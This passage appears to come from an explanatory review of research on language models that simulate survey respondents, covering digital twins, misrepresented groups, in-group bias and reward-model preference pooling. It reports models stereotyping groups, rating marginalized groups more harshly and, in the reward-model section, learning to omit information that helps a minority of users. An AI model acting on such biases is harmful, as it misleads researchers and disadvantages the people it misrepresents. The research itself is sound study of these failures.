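A model given only eight earlier answers might reasonably rely on the profile. Digital twins provide a harder test because they are built from much more information about each person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and other topics. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes in total.

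The correlation between the full twins' answers and those of the people they simulated, calculated separately for each outcome, averaged 0.197. For twins given only 14 demographic facts, including party and ideology, it averaged 0.145. Accuracy, defined as 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale, was 0.748 for the full twins, 0.746 for the demographic twins, 0.734 for a model with no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

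More information can improve the correlation without improving accuracy. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Their demographic twins might both answer 3, while their full twins might answer 3 and 5. The full twins' answers are in the right order, but each is still 1 point off, as the demographic twins' answers were.

Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographic stereotypes. Part of their evidence is that the full twins' answers were closer to the demographic twins' answers than to those of the people they simulated (an average distance of 0.132 versus 0.252, on a scale from 0 to 1). But the same model produced both sets of twins, so they share its quirks, and human answers contain noise that neither set could predict. The 500 answers also shifted the full twins' predictions away from the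 demographic twins' by an average of up to 13 percent of the scale, but made them hardly more accurate.

So the evidence for stereotyping is weaker than the evidence that the twins make poor use of the information they are given about a person. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem. The highest correlation Peng and colleagues got with any setup was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

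### Is a simulated answer only a best guess?

Many of these results can be explained without assuming a flaw in the model. If all you know about someone is that she is 47, lives in a Polish town and has 14 years of education, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average answer of people like her. If you made 14,000 guesses this way, the descriptions would determine them completely, and they would vary less than the people's actual answers, as the waiter's guesses did. The only mistake would be to treat the guesses as simulated people.

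This defense explains why the twins' answers were less spread out than those of the people they simulated in 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes, and why personas' answers are repetitive. It also fits another result from Suchecki and Florès, who used their regression to estimate the average answer of people with each description. The models' answers followed these averages more closely than real people's answers did, with correlations of 0.59 for Gemini, 0.55 for GPT-5-mini and 0.44 for real people.

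But the models guessed poorly. Perfect guesses would have a correlation of 1 with the averages and, like the regression's predictions, about 0.44 with the actual people's answers. The two models' guesses had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.26 with those answers. For the population as a whole, they were also off by an average of 0.44 and 0.50 standard deviations, mostly toward more political interest, more concern about the climate and more trust in others' good intentions.

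The variance is also a problem for the defense. A perfect guesser would give the average answer for each description, and those averages have a variance of 0.192. Answers from a random draw of real people would have the same 0.192 of variance predictable from the description, plus 0.808 that is not. The models' predictable variance, at 0.617 and 0.468, is too high by either standard. Forcing a model to choose one option may account for some of the excess. The regression also learned from thousands of human answers to the same questions, which a researcher with a new question would not have.

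The defense works best when a user needs only a rough average. A company that wants to know which of three wrappers retired teachers prefer can use a best guess, provided the errors are similar for all three. Suchecki and Florès consider simulated respondents suitable for testing questionnaires and for rough comparisons between broad population segments. Wang, Shan and Ku's results suggest that such comparisons should exclude attitudes broken down by religion or ethnic origin.

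Simulating a group by its average doesn't work when the answer depends on how much its members differ. If nine in ten teachers rate a snack's wrapper 7 out of 10 and the rest rate it 0, the average is 6.3. A simulated sample in which every teacher answers 6 gets the average nearly right but leaves out the tenth of teachers who might stop buying the snack.

Researchers need to check a model's probabilities before relying on them to preserve the spread of people's answers. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations* (2026) recommends comparing the probabilities with how often people give each answer, and checking the combinations of answers that a study will use. The order of the questions should not change the results. For example, predicting car loans from credit-card debt should produce the same share of people with both as predicting credit-card debt from car loans.

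The defense that a simulation is only a best guess is weakest for digital twins, because a best guess about a person should improve as evidence about that person accumulates, as the waiter's guess about a local does over 16 tips. If a twin built from 500 of a shopper's answers predicts her next answer no more accurately than her age, income and party would, it is a poor guess about her, even if nobody mistakes it for her.

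## Which groups are represented worst, and are differences shrunk or exaggerated?

A pollster does not need each simulated answer to match a particular person. If errors about individuals cancel out within every group, the figures for the groups are still right. But errors can also cancel out between groups, leaving the overall figure right and the group figures wrong. In the night bus example, the model in which rural residents wanted the buses and city residents opposed them still produced the correct national figure of 50 percent.

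The survey company Verasight ran into this problem. In its first test of synthetic samples, they came within four percentage points of the population's answers to frequently asked political questions. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, explain that this overall accuracy was the product of many errors about subgroups. Their newer test found that synthetic samples fail to reproduce human response patterns on non-political questions too. (Verasight surveys real people for a living, so these results suit it.)

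Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' opinions with those of American demographic groups. According to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), they found that adults aged 65 or older were among the groups that the models' default answers represented least well. Describing a group in the prompt helped only modestly, though Santurkar and colleagues did not try this with age groups. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that personas could match a survey's overall results without matching the links between people's characteristics and their opinions. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, point out that later researchers mostly cited that study as a success because of the overall results.

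### Education, income, work and race

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), published in December, is one of the broadest comparisons. It used persona prompting with three leading models and compared their answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Ratto compared groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

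Across all the questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Their answers for specific groups were also less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Da Silva and colleagues had found the same with other data.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* measures this failure by comparing models' answers with interviews. When the researchers asked five open models directly about groups defined by party, the answers were as useful as 3 to 6 interviews with a group's members, compared with 11 interviews for the overall survey result. For the twenty groups in the General Social Survey, the answers were as useful as 5 to 11 interviews, compared with 36 for the overall result.

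This is a demanding standard, because knowing the overall result means someone has already run a survey. Models do better when compared with individual people. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied subjective labeling tasks and identified conditions, common in practice, under which a model predicts a group's overall opinion better than human annotators do, including annotators from that group. The two results are compatible because people can misjudge what other members of their group think, so a model can be more accurate than they are and still be much less accurate than a survey.

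Sampling noise could explain part of Ratto's pattern, because racial minorities are often small groups in a national sample. But people with less education or lower incomes are not small groups, so noise is a poor explanation for the models' errors about them.

Some errors concern people's experiences rather than their opinions. On specific questions, Ratto's models erased real differences between groups in experiences such as access to services. A health ministry that used such personas might conclude that poor patients can see a doctor as easily as rich ones, and build its next clinic in the wrong district.

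### Republicans and Black adults

Chapekis and colleagues tested digital twins against high-quality polls of the American public. The twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

AI models seem to have a fairly general problem representing Republicans, who do not fit Ratto's pattern of disadvantage. Pew Research Center summarizes earlier studies as finding that AI represents Republican viewpoints less well than Democratic ones. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models predicted people's views on vaccine safety, and all three were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. A shortage of text is unlikely to be the cause, because Republicans are numerous and write a great deal online.

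One plausible cause is a bias that shifts every persona's answers in the same direction. For example, Suchecki and Florès found that their two models overstated concern about the climate. If a model shifts everyone's answers toward the view that climate change is urgent, its errors will be larger for people further from that view, who in the United States are mostly Republicans.

For Black adults, the cause may be that models rely too heavily on political party. Shor and colleagues had 18 models, from large commercial ones to very small ones, predict individual Americans' answers to policy questions in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study. The models relied heavily on the person's party on every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately. Most Black Americans are Democrats, but Black Democrats are on average more religious and less liberal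 than White Democrats. A model that relies mainly on party would predict that Black Democrats hold the same opinions as Democrats in general.

### Rare combinations

Relying on party should make the models least accurate for people whose other characteristics suggest a different party, and Shor and colleagues found that the models did substantially worse for less common groups such as Black Republicans. This matters commercially because sellers of simulated respondents often promote them as most useful for studying hard-to-reach groups.

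Such errors are hard to detect in the overall result. If Black Republicans make up 1 percent of a population and a model is wrong about them by 30 points because it treats them like any other Republicans, the overall result moves by only 0.3 points. A survey of 1,000 people would include about ten Black Republicans, too few to reveal the mistake. Buyers therefore have the most trouble checking a simulation on the groups where it would save the most money.

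Pollsters use multilevel regression and poststratification to estimate opinion in small groups such as Black Republicans. The method estimates a small group's opinion partly from larger groups that share some of its characteristics, then weights each estimate by the group's share of the population. For Black Republicans, it would use the answers of other Black people and other Republicans, as well as those of the few Black Republicans in the sample. This method depends on assumptions too, but researchers can inspect them, and it keeps race as a predictor even though party usually predicts better.

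Limited capacity could explain why models do badly on rare combinations, but a model with ample capacity would make the same errors if it had learned to rely on party affiliation. Shor and colleagues' results do not distinguish between these explanations. Larger models generally did better, which is consistent with the capacity explanation, but the researchers did not see enough improvement over time to suggest that further development would solve the problem. Their paper dates from January 2026, so it does not cover later models.

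Changing only the order of the facts in the prompt could move the overall results by ten points or more. A ranking of the worst-represented groups based on a single prompt may therefore change if the prompt lists a person's age before their race.

### Singapore

Most of this evidence is American, but Tan and colleagues (2026) tested personas of Singaporeans. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) reports that the simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

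Chinese people are the majority in Singapore, so the result for them might reflect how often a model encounters each group. But Christians are a minority there, outnumbered by Buddhists. The models' better results for Christians more likely come from their training text, much of which is in English and from countries where Christianity is the largest religion. The result for Malays aged 35 to 44 needs more caution, because a national sample of 2,000 people would include only about 50 of them.

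In their own test with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, Lam and colleagues created 30 personas for each of 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey. They asked the personas about immigration and whether various kinds of behavior can be justified. The personas' average answers matched the population's moderately well, but their answers varied less than real people's. The personas also distorted how opinions relate to one another, as Barrie and Cerina's did for Americans.

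### Do the same groups always lose?

Boelaert and colleagues (2025), whose data da Silva and colleagues reanalyzed, seem to contradict Ratto. They found that models' errors varied arbitrarily by model and topic and did not consistently disfavor particular groups. They called this pattern machine bias, to distinguish it from the social biases that critics of language models usually have in mind.

da Silva and colleagues describe the mechanism. A model's answers barely vary between groups, so its error about a group depends mostly on how far that group's real answers are from the model's average answer. Say a model gives 60 percent for every group when asked whether most people can be trusted, and the real figures are 58 percent for students, 45 for shopkeepers and 30 for farm workers. The model is then wrong by 2, 15 and 30 points. On weekly religious attendance, the same model might give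 25 percent for everyone, when the real figures are 5, 15 and 27. Now it is wrong by 20, 10 and 2 points, and the farm workers have gone from worst represented to best.

Both findings can be true, because a weak tendency may not show on a few questions but still be clear over many. Suppose a model's average answer is closer to the opinions of better-educated people on 60 percent of questions and to those of less-educated people on the other 40 percent. With four questions, as in Boelaert and colleagues' data, the model would be closer to the better-educated group on at least three only 48 percent of the time. With 200 questions, it would be closer to that group on a majority more than 99 percent of the time. Ratto combined questions from ten surveys and seven topics, which makes a weak tendency much easier to detect.

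Ratto also found a lot of the arbitrariness that Boelaert and colleagues describe. Models varied in how they distorted groups, and sometimes misrepresented the same groups in different ways on the same question. Disadvantaged groups are represented less accurately on average, but this average is a poor guide to what a particular model will get wrong about a particular subject.

Studies differ on which age groups models represent badly. Older Americans were among the worst represented in Santurkar and colleagues' study, and *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* cites another study in which accuracy fell with age, most clearly in Chile. But in Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's study, Generation Z was among the groups that the four models misportrayed most often. These studies used different models and measures, so old and young people could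 both be badly represented, in different ways. The paper on prompt changes recommends checking subgroups separately for each model, question and population.

### Shrunk or exaggerated?

Researchers also disagree about whether AI models shrink or exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the Pew report, Chapekis and colleagues found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate these differences and to portray some answers as nearly universal. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found exaggeration, especially on questions linked to politics and identity.

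Other studies found that models shrink the differences between groups. In the profile-swapping study by Wang, Shan and Ku, the median model's differences were about a fifth of their real size. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports an even weaker response. Replacing a persona's entire demographic identity moved the model's answers by less than 2 percent of their error, and not reliably in the right direction. An answer that was wrong by 20 points would change by less than 0.4 points. Ratto found both shrinking and exaggeration, depending on the topic.

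Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure differences. Many express a difference between groups in standard deviations, or as the share of total variation that group membership explains. Both measures depend on how much people vary within each group, which models usually understate. The table shows an invented example in which two equal-sized groups rate a policy on a ten-point scale.

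| | Difference between averages | Standard deviation within groups | Difference in standard deviations | Variance explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1 point | 2 points | 0.5 | 6% |
| Model with the same difference | 1 point | 1 point | 1.0 | 20% |
| Model with a smaller difference | 0.75 points | 1 point | 0.75 | 12% |

The model in the second row gets both averages exactly right but halves the variation within groups. As a result, the difference between groups is twice as large in standard deviations, and group membership explains more than three times as much of the variance. The model in the last row shrinks the difference in points but exaggerates it by the other two measures.

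Exaggerated differences can mislead a researcher who uses a silicon sample to plan a study with real people. Suppose the silicon sample shows a difference of one standard deviation between two groups, but the real difference is half that. She would need about 16 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the simulated difference, and about 63 for the same chance of detecting the real one. With only 16, she would miss the real difference roughly seven times out of ten.

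*When Synthetic Users Fail* reports shares of variance, which can rise either because group averages move apart or because answers within groups become more alike. In the General Social Survey, people's political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60 to 69 percent in the models. A model could produce those figures with every group's average correct if the standard deviation within groups fell to about a quarter of its real size. On confidence in banks, however, the share rose from about 1.5 percent to as much as 67 percent. If the averages stayed the same, the standard deviation within groups would have to fall to less than a tenth of its real size. That is hardly possible on a question with only a few answer options, so the model must have moved the averages apart as well.

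A model also distorts differences between groups if it always picks the most common answer in a persona's group. It exaggerates differences where the groups' majorities disagree, as with the simulated renters and homeowners, and erases them where the majorities agree. If 85 percent of rich people and 65 percent of poor people can get a doctor's appointment within a week, the model gives 100 percent for both, and the 20-point difference disappears.

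The nearly universal answers in Pew's test suggest that real models do something close to this. It would also explain why models so often exaggerate differences on partisan questions, where majorities disagree by definition. And it would explain how Ratto's models could erase differences in access to services while exaggerating others by education, sex and race.

Models can widen differences further by choosing "not sure" less often than people do. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* cites a comparison in which people chose "not sure" about 16 percent of the time and synthetic respondents only 4 percent. Suppose 64 percent of one party supports a policy, 20 percent opposes it and 16 percent is not sure, while in the other party 20 percent supports it, 64 percent opposes it and 16 percent is not sure. Support differs by 44 points. If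 a model moves 12 of the 16 "not sure" points to each party's majority side, the difference grows to 56 points.

None of this explains the compression that Wang, Shan and Ku found, because they averaged the models' probabilities. Their models responded too weakly to some of the labels. How strongly a model responds seems to depend on the kind of label. Party had a strong influence in Shor and colleagues' study, as did political views in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, but *Readable, Faithful, Used* found that race-based attributes were the weakest and the most sensitive to changes in the prompt. A study whose prompts state people's politics is therefore more likely to find exaggeration than one whose prompts state only their race.

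More information about each person does not reliably correct such errors. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight added voter-file data and earlier attitudes to the twins' profiles and used a better model. Predictions of how people would vote in the 2026 midterms improved, but predictions of whether they approved of Donald Trump's performance got worse, and predictions of their views on immigration remained badly wrong.

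Whether models shrink differences also depends on the topic, though no simple rule covers it. Ratto's models erased differences in people's experiences, while Wang, Shan and Ku's reproduced most of the differences in savings and debts. This may be because income is a better clue to how much someone has saved than to whether they can find a doctor.

The most consistent finding is that models usually understate variation within groups. They can either shrink or exaggerate differences between groups, measured in points, and are most likely to exaggerate them when the prompt states a person's politics and the question divides the parties. According to Pew's summary of earlier research, AI estimates both stereotype groups and understate disagreement. Both can be true because a model can make Democrats and Republicans disagree too much with each other and too little among themselves.

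### Groups that researchers seldom test

Any list of the worst-represented groups leaves out those that nobody has tested. Of the 211 papers that Sen and colleagues reviewed, all from before December 2024, 42 percent studied only the United States, either explicitly or by using categories such as "Republican" or "Native American". Another 36 percent did not define the population they studied. Only 18 percent named a population elsewhere, and 4 percent tried to cover the whole world.

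Within those populations, researchers mostly tested the largest groups. Only 22 percent of the papers included any gender category other than male and female. Many papers did not list their categories, and fewer than half of those that did included marginalized groups. As a result, when a paper reports that a model represents people well "by race", readers may not be able to tell whether Native Americans were included.

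Of the papers that did not define a population, 45 percent concluded that models were representative, compared with 22 percent of those that explicitly studied the United States and 11 percent of those with a global scope. Some of this gap may come from how Sen and colleagues classified the papers, since they counted a paper as favorable to models if it reduced a model's bias. But papers with unfavorable conclusions also included marginalized racial and gender groups more often, as one would expect if the errors are concentrated in groups that the other papers left out.

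Newer studies fill only some of these gaps. Ratto's comparison covers income and employment, which matter a great deal for the results, but not religion or disability. Some groups have no good survey to compare a model with. Household surveys usually leave out prisoners, people in nursing homes and most homeless people, so a model could be wrong about all of them and none of these tests would show it.

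## Do models speak better of some groups than of others?

A model can describe a group favorably but in little detail, as GPT-4 did when it called Latina women vibrant and Black women strong. Favoritism is therefore separate from homogeneity bias. Psychologists divide favoritism into in-group solidarity, which is warmth toward one's own group, and out-group hostility, which is coldness toward others. People often show solidarity with their own group without wishing others harm.

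### Sentences about "we" and "they"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, looked for both tendencies in 77 language models. They gave 56 of the models only the words "We are" or "They are" and let each model finish the sentence. After discarding very short and repetitive sentences, they had 1,000 sentences per model for each opening. A separate program then labeled every sentence positive, neutral or negative.

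The odds of a positive sentence were 1.93 times as high after "We are" as after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 2.15 times as high after "They are" as after "We are". Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30 percent of the "They are" sentences were positive, an odds ratio of 1.93 would mean that 45 percent of the "We are" sentences were, which is 1.5 times the share rather than nearly twice. Only four of the 56 models showed no solidarity, and only six showed no hostility.

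The models probably learned this from their training text. When Hu and colleagues scored human sentences from four large collections of web text, the odds ratios were 1.68 for solidarity and 1.70 for hostility. Most of the models did not differ significantly from these human averages.

However, "we" doesn't name any demographic group here. Businesses, clubs and charities write "We are" when they describe themselves, and they do so favorably. "They are" can begin a sentence about politicians or about a pair of shoes that fell apart. Hu and colleagues got similar results when they took the topic of each sentence into account, but a plumber's website and an angry customer's review have the same topic but differ in tone. The experiment therefore shows a pattern in how people use two pronouns, and further evidence would be needed to show prejudice against anyone.

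The pattern is more worrying when "they" refers to a particular group. Hu and colleagues further trained three families of models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. The odds ratio for solidarity with "we" rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and the one for hostility toward "they" rose from 1.83 to 6.50. One model trained on Republican tweets completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America". When the researchers removed positive sentences about "we" and negative sentences about "they" from the tweets, a small model was about as biased after training as before, or less.

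Models trained to follow instructions showed weaker effects, with odds ratios mostly below 2. A difference in prompts may explain part of this. Many of these models repeat themselves when asked to complete "We are", so Hu and colleagues put a random sentence from the web before the request. Among the few models that could handle both prompts, changing the prompt raised the bias in some and lowered it in others. Among models of the same family and size, instruction training reduced hostility but not solidarity. Training on human preferences reduced both, though again with different prompts.

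The pattern persists in later models. *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) found solidarity in all five models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, and hostility in four. GPT-4.1 scored the sentences, including its own, and its scores differed from human ones by an average of 12.6 points out of 100. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) then traced the pattern inside four older open models. Disrupting the internal connections that contributed most to the pattern weakened it, but also damaged the models' general command of language. One would expect this if the pattern is part of how the models learned to use ordinary pronouns.

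Naming the groups does not fully solve the problem. In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten Chinese models in Mandarin. Some prompts named one of 240 social groups, as in "As X, we are" or "As X, they are". With prompts that used only the pronouns, nearly all the models favored "we", but many of the odds ratios were only between 1.0 and 1.2. With named groups, one raw model's ratios were typically above 1.4 for gender, race and nationality, but close to or below 1 for ethnicity and education.

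But both sentences in such a pair concern the same group, so the comparison shows whether a model speaks better of women as "we" than as "they", but not whether it speaks better of men than of women. Written Mandarin allows a more direct test because it has a separate "they" for groups of women. In several models, sentences with this pronoun scored as more toxic than sentences with the default "they".

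### Ratings of named groups

Asking models to rate particular groups comes closer to measuring prejudice. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 intersectional identities, which combine attributes such as race, gender and sexuality. The models rated marginalized groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than the people did, and privileged groups, such as White heterosexual men, more positively.

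Khan and colleagues found that the average earth mover's distance between human and model ratings was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32, which they calculated from differences within the human ratings. They also used a ratio to compare how closely each model matched people's ratings of different subgroups. A common rule of thumb for discrimination in American hiring is that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. The researchers applied the same threshold to their ratio, and all five models fell below it for disability, race, nationality, language and socioeconomic status.

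The human raters have prejudices too, so their ratings are not a neutral standard. They may also have softened their ratings because they knew that researchers would read them, while a model learns partly from people who write anonymously. But Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether models can replace participants in studies of stereotypes. A replacement would have to reproduce both the participants' prejudice and any restraint in their ratings, so the models fail whether or not the raters softened their answers.

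Some of the gap could also come from a general tendency to exaggerate. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had models and 198 people rate invented personalities. The models rated the attractive ones higher and the unattractive ones lower than people did, while the gender of the profile had no significant overall effect. If the people in Khan and colleagues' study already rated privileged groups somewhat higher, models that exaggerate in this way would widen the difference, which would still disadvantage marginalized groups.

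A broader test suggests that newer models still have this problem. Giskard's *StereoTales* had 23 leading models write more than 650,000 stories in ten languages, then looked for demographic attributes that occurred together more often than by chance. It found over 1,500 such associations, many of them common to all the models. Based on judgments from 247 people, it concluded that every model produced some harmful associations. Most of these were specific to a language or cultural region, so a test in English alone would miss many of them.

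Some bias scores don't show which group comes off worse. In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) had six older models choose ten times between two versions of a sentence from Reddit, such as one about a Christian and one about a Muslim. A model scored 0 if it chose each version five times and 1 if it always chose the same one. Religion had the highest average, at 0.313, compared with 0.290 for race and 0.273 for gender. Choosing at random would give an average of 0.246. A model would score 1 whether it always chose the stereotype or always chose its opposite. As Sun points out, the scores measure how lopsided the choices are, so they can't show whether the models favor Christians or Muslims.

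### Models told to take a side

Persona prompting assigns a model an in-group. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rate its agreement with six statements typical of Republicans and six typical of Democrats, from −3 to +3. They asked about each statement 100 times, first without assigning an identity and then with a Republican or Democratic one.

| Identity in the prompt | Agreement with Republican statements | Agreement with Democratic statements |
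|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | +2.43 |
| Republican | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | +2.84 |

The Republican identity raised agreement with Republican statements by 2.43 points and lowered agreement with Democratic ones by 2.97. The Democratic identity had smaller effects, raising agreement with Democratic statements by 0.41 and lowering agreement with Republican ones by 1.02. Dong and colleagues conclude that out-group bias was at least as strong as in-group favoritism.

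The difference in size comes from the limits of the scale. Without an assigned identity, GPT-4o already agreed so strongly with the Democratic statements that its score could rise by only 0.57. With the Democratic identity, it rose by 72 percent of that, while agreement with the Republican statements fell by 69 percent of the distance to −3. For the Republican identity, the equivalent figures are 54 and 55 percent. As a share of the available distance, the model moved toward one party's statements about as much as it moved away from the other's.

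"Hostility" is also too strong a word for these results, because the statements concern policies and values, such as whether the rich pay too much tax, and someone can reject all of the other party's policies without disliking its voters. The prompts combined a party label with a description of the party's view of government services and the free market. When Dong and colleagues used only the label or only the description, the effects were much smaller.

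They found similar shifts for gender. When given no identity, GPT-4o favored women over men on many questions and strongly opposed hostile sexism against women. When given a male identity, it also strongly opposed sexism against men.

An earlier paper, *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024), reported a larger imbalance. ChatGPT answered questions about individualism and collectivism in six languages, with an individualist persona in the Western languages and a collectivist one in the Eastern languages. On average, the persona moved ChatGPT's answers three times as far from the opposing values as toward the persona's own. The limits of the scale may have inflated this figure as well.

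A model can also stereotype a group less when it is prompted to answer as a member of that group. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found this in a model's ratings of people who speak Straattaal, a Dutch street language.

Prama and colleagues' 2025 study comes closer to measuring hostility, because it also had models with liberal and conservative personas complete the words "They are". GPT-4.1's completions scored 45 out of 100 for hostility without a persona, 69 with a liberal persona and 87 with a conservative one. In all five models, the conservative personas were more hostile than the liberal ones. They may portray conservatives unfairly or accurately imitate how some of them write. We can't tell which from this study, because it included no real partisans for comparison.

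### Simulating a bias and having one

In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison. They wanted personas that answer as members of a group would, including on questions about the group's opponents, which people are known to answer with bias.

Their method replaces the usual list of attributes with a long, invented life story. A raw language model plays someone being interviewed for an oral history and answers up to ten open questions, such as one about where the person grew up. Each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next. A second model checks every answer and rejects those that contradict earlier ones or turn into computer code. The researchers produced about 40,000 life stories this way and gave each invented person a questionnaire on traits such as age, income and party. They then matched these people to real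 survey respondents and asked a model the survey's questions with the matched life story in its prompt.

In a Pew survey, Democrats and Republicans rated each party's members on traits such as morality and intelligence. The hostility gap is the difference between how a party's own members rate it and how its opponents do. The table gives the average gap for the two parties and the effect size, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

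| Respondents | Hostility gap | Effect size | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.62 | 2.24 | 0.72 |
| Mixtral with a list of attributes | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Mixtral with a life story | 1.29 | 1.43 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with expert notes on a life story | 1.38 | 3.70 | 0.37 |

Mixtral came closest to the human gap among the raw models. Life stories doubled its gap, to about 80 percent of the human one. GPT-4o was tested with a different method, in which models playing experts, such as a psychologist, first wrote notes about the person. GPT-4o's gap was slightly closer to the human one than Mixtral's, but its ratings varied only about half as much as people's. It rarely used the ends of the scale, so it left out the partisans who think the other side is much more immoral than most people.

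Kang and colleagues also tested how people think their opponents see them. Real partisans expect the other party to rate them more harshly than it does. When personas were lists of attributes, Llama 3.1 got the direction wrong, with a gap of −0.77 for Republicans, compared with 1.18 among real people. With life stories, its gap was 1.01. Life stories did not give the closest match in every comparison, and the personas usually matched Republicans less closely than Democrats. The life stories are also fiction written by language models, so they may contain the same stereotypes as shorter personas, in more convincing detail.

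All these measures count bias as success. Mistral-Small, another raw model, had a hostility gap of only 0.09 when it worked from a list of attributes. It treated the two parties almost equally, as an assistant should when someone asks which party's voters are more honest, but this was the least accurate simulation of American partisans in the experiment.

A model simulates a bias if the prompt calls for a biased person and the bias changes with the person described. It has a bias if the bias appears unprompted or stays when the persona changes. Neither definition requires the model to hold beliefs. GPT-3 was simulating a bias when it wrote as a strong Democrat and listed insults for Republicans. GPT-4o's preference for Democratic statements was its own, because it appeared when the prompt gave no identity and remained when Dong and colleagues told the model to answer as a "Human" or as a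 political independent.

A single answer can reflect both faithful imitation and harshness added by the model. If real Democrats rate Republicans' honesty at 4 out of 10 and simulated Democrats rate it at 2, faithful imitation explains the drop from a neutral rating to 4, and the model added the other 2 points. Similarly, in Khan and colleagues' ratings, the models were harsher on marginalized groups than the people they were simulating, and faithful imitation doesn't explain the excess.

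The two goals can also conflict. Kang and colleagues used raw models for their life stories because they found that raw models express a wider range of opinions and moral judgments than chatbots do. The training that reduced hostility in Hu and colleagues' study may therefore make a model a fairer assistant but worse at simulating hostile people.

Sometimes the prompt doesn't make clear which of the two the user wants. Suppose a user begins with "You are an experienced recruiter" and asks the model to rank ten job applicants. The user might be a sociologist studying discrimination, who needs the ranking that real recruiters would produce, including any unfair preference for certain names. But a company that is hiring might type the same words and need a ranking without that preference.

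## What happens to groups when a system learns or guesses what people want?

In most of the experiments described so far, a prompt told the model which group to represent. Chatbots usually get no such instruction. Their makers pool the choices of many people into one reward model, and their users ask questions without giving an age or a race. Group membership still affects the answers because larger groups contribute more of the pooled choices and chatbots pick up clues about who is asking.

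### From many choices to one score

A reward model gives every answer a score, *r*. To learn the scores from comparisons, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

*P*(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))).

Suppose someone asks how to arrange a funeral. Of the people comparing answers, 70 percent prefer A, a brisk checklist, and 30 percent prefer B, a checklist with a few words of sympathy. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives 0.7, where *r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if everyone found the two answers nearly equal and each person picked A seven times out of ten, so we can't tell from the gap whether the population is divided or undecided.

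The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. A chatbot that only maximized the score would give everyone A, including the 30 percent who wanted B. In practice, developers subtract a penalty, scaled by a number β, for departing from the original model. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the odds of A after training are (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). With β = 1, the chatbot gives A 70 percent of the time, which matches the population. With β = 0.1, it gives B only about once in 4,800 replies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, calls this narrowing "preference collapse".

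Comparisons also leave out how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants, while the other 20 percent gain 10 points. Mentioning the grants would give users an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But in 80 percent of comparisons, the user prefers the answer that omits the grants, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

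Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has. Asking people to rate answers on a scale would capture some of the strength of preference that comparisons miss, but one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous, because it favors the people with the most extreme preferences.

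### Pooling as a voting rule

Pooling can produce stranger results when there are three or more answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, if it has plenty of data and people compare every pair equally often. An answer's Borda score is the sum of the shares of people who prefer it to each alternative.

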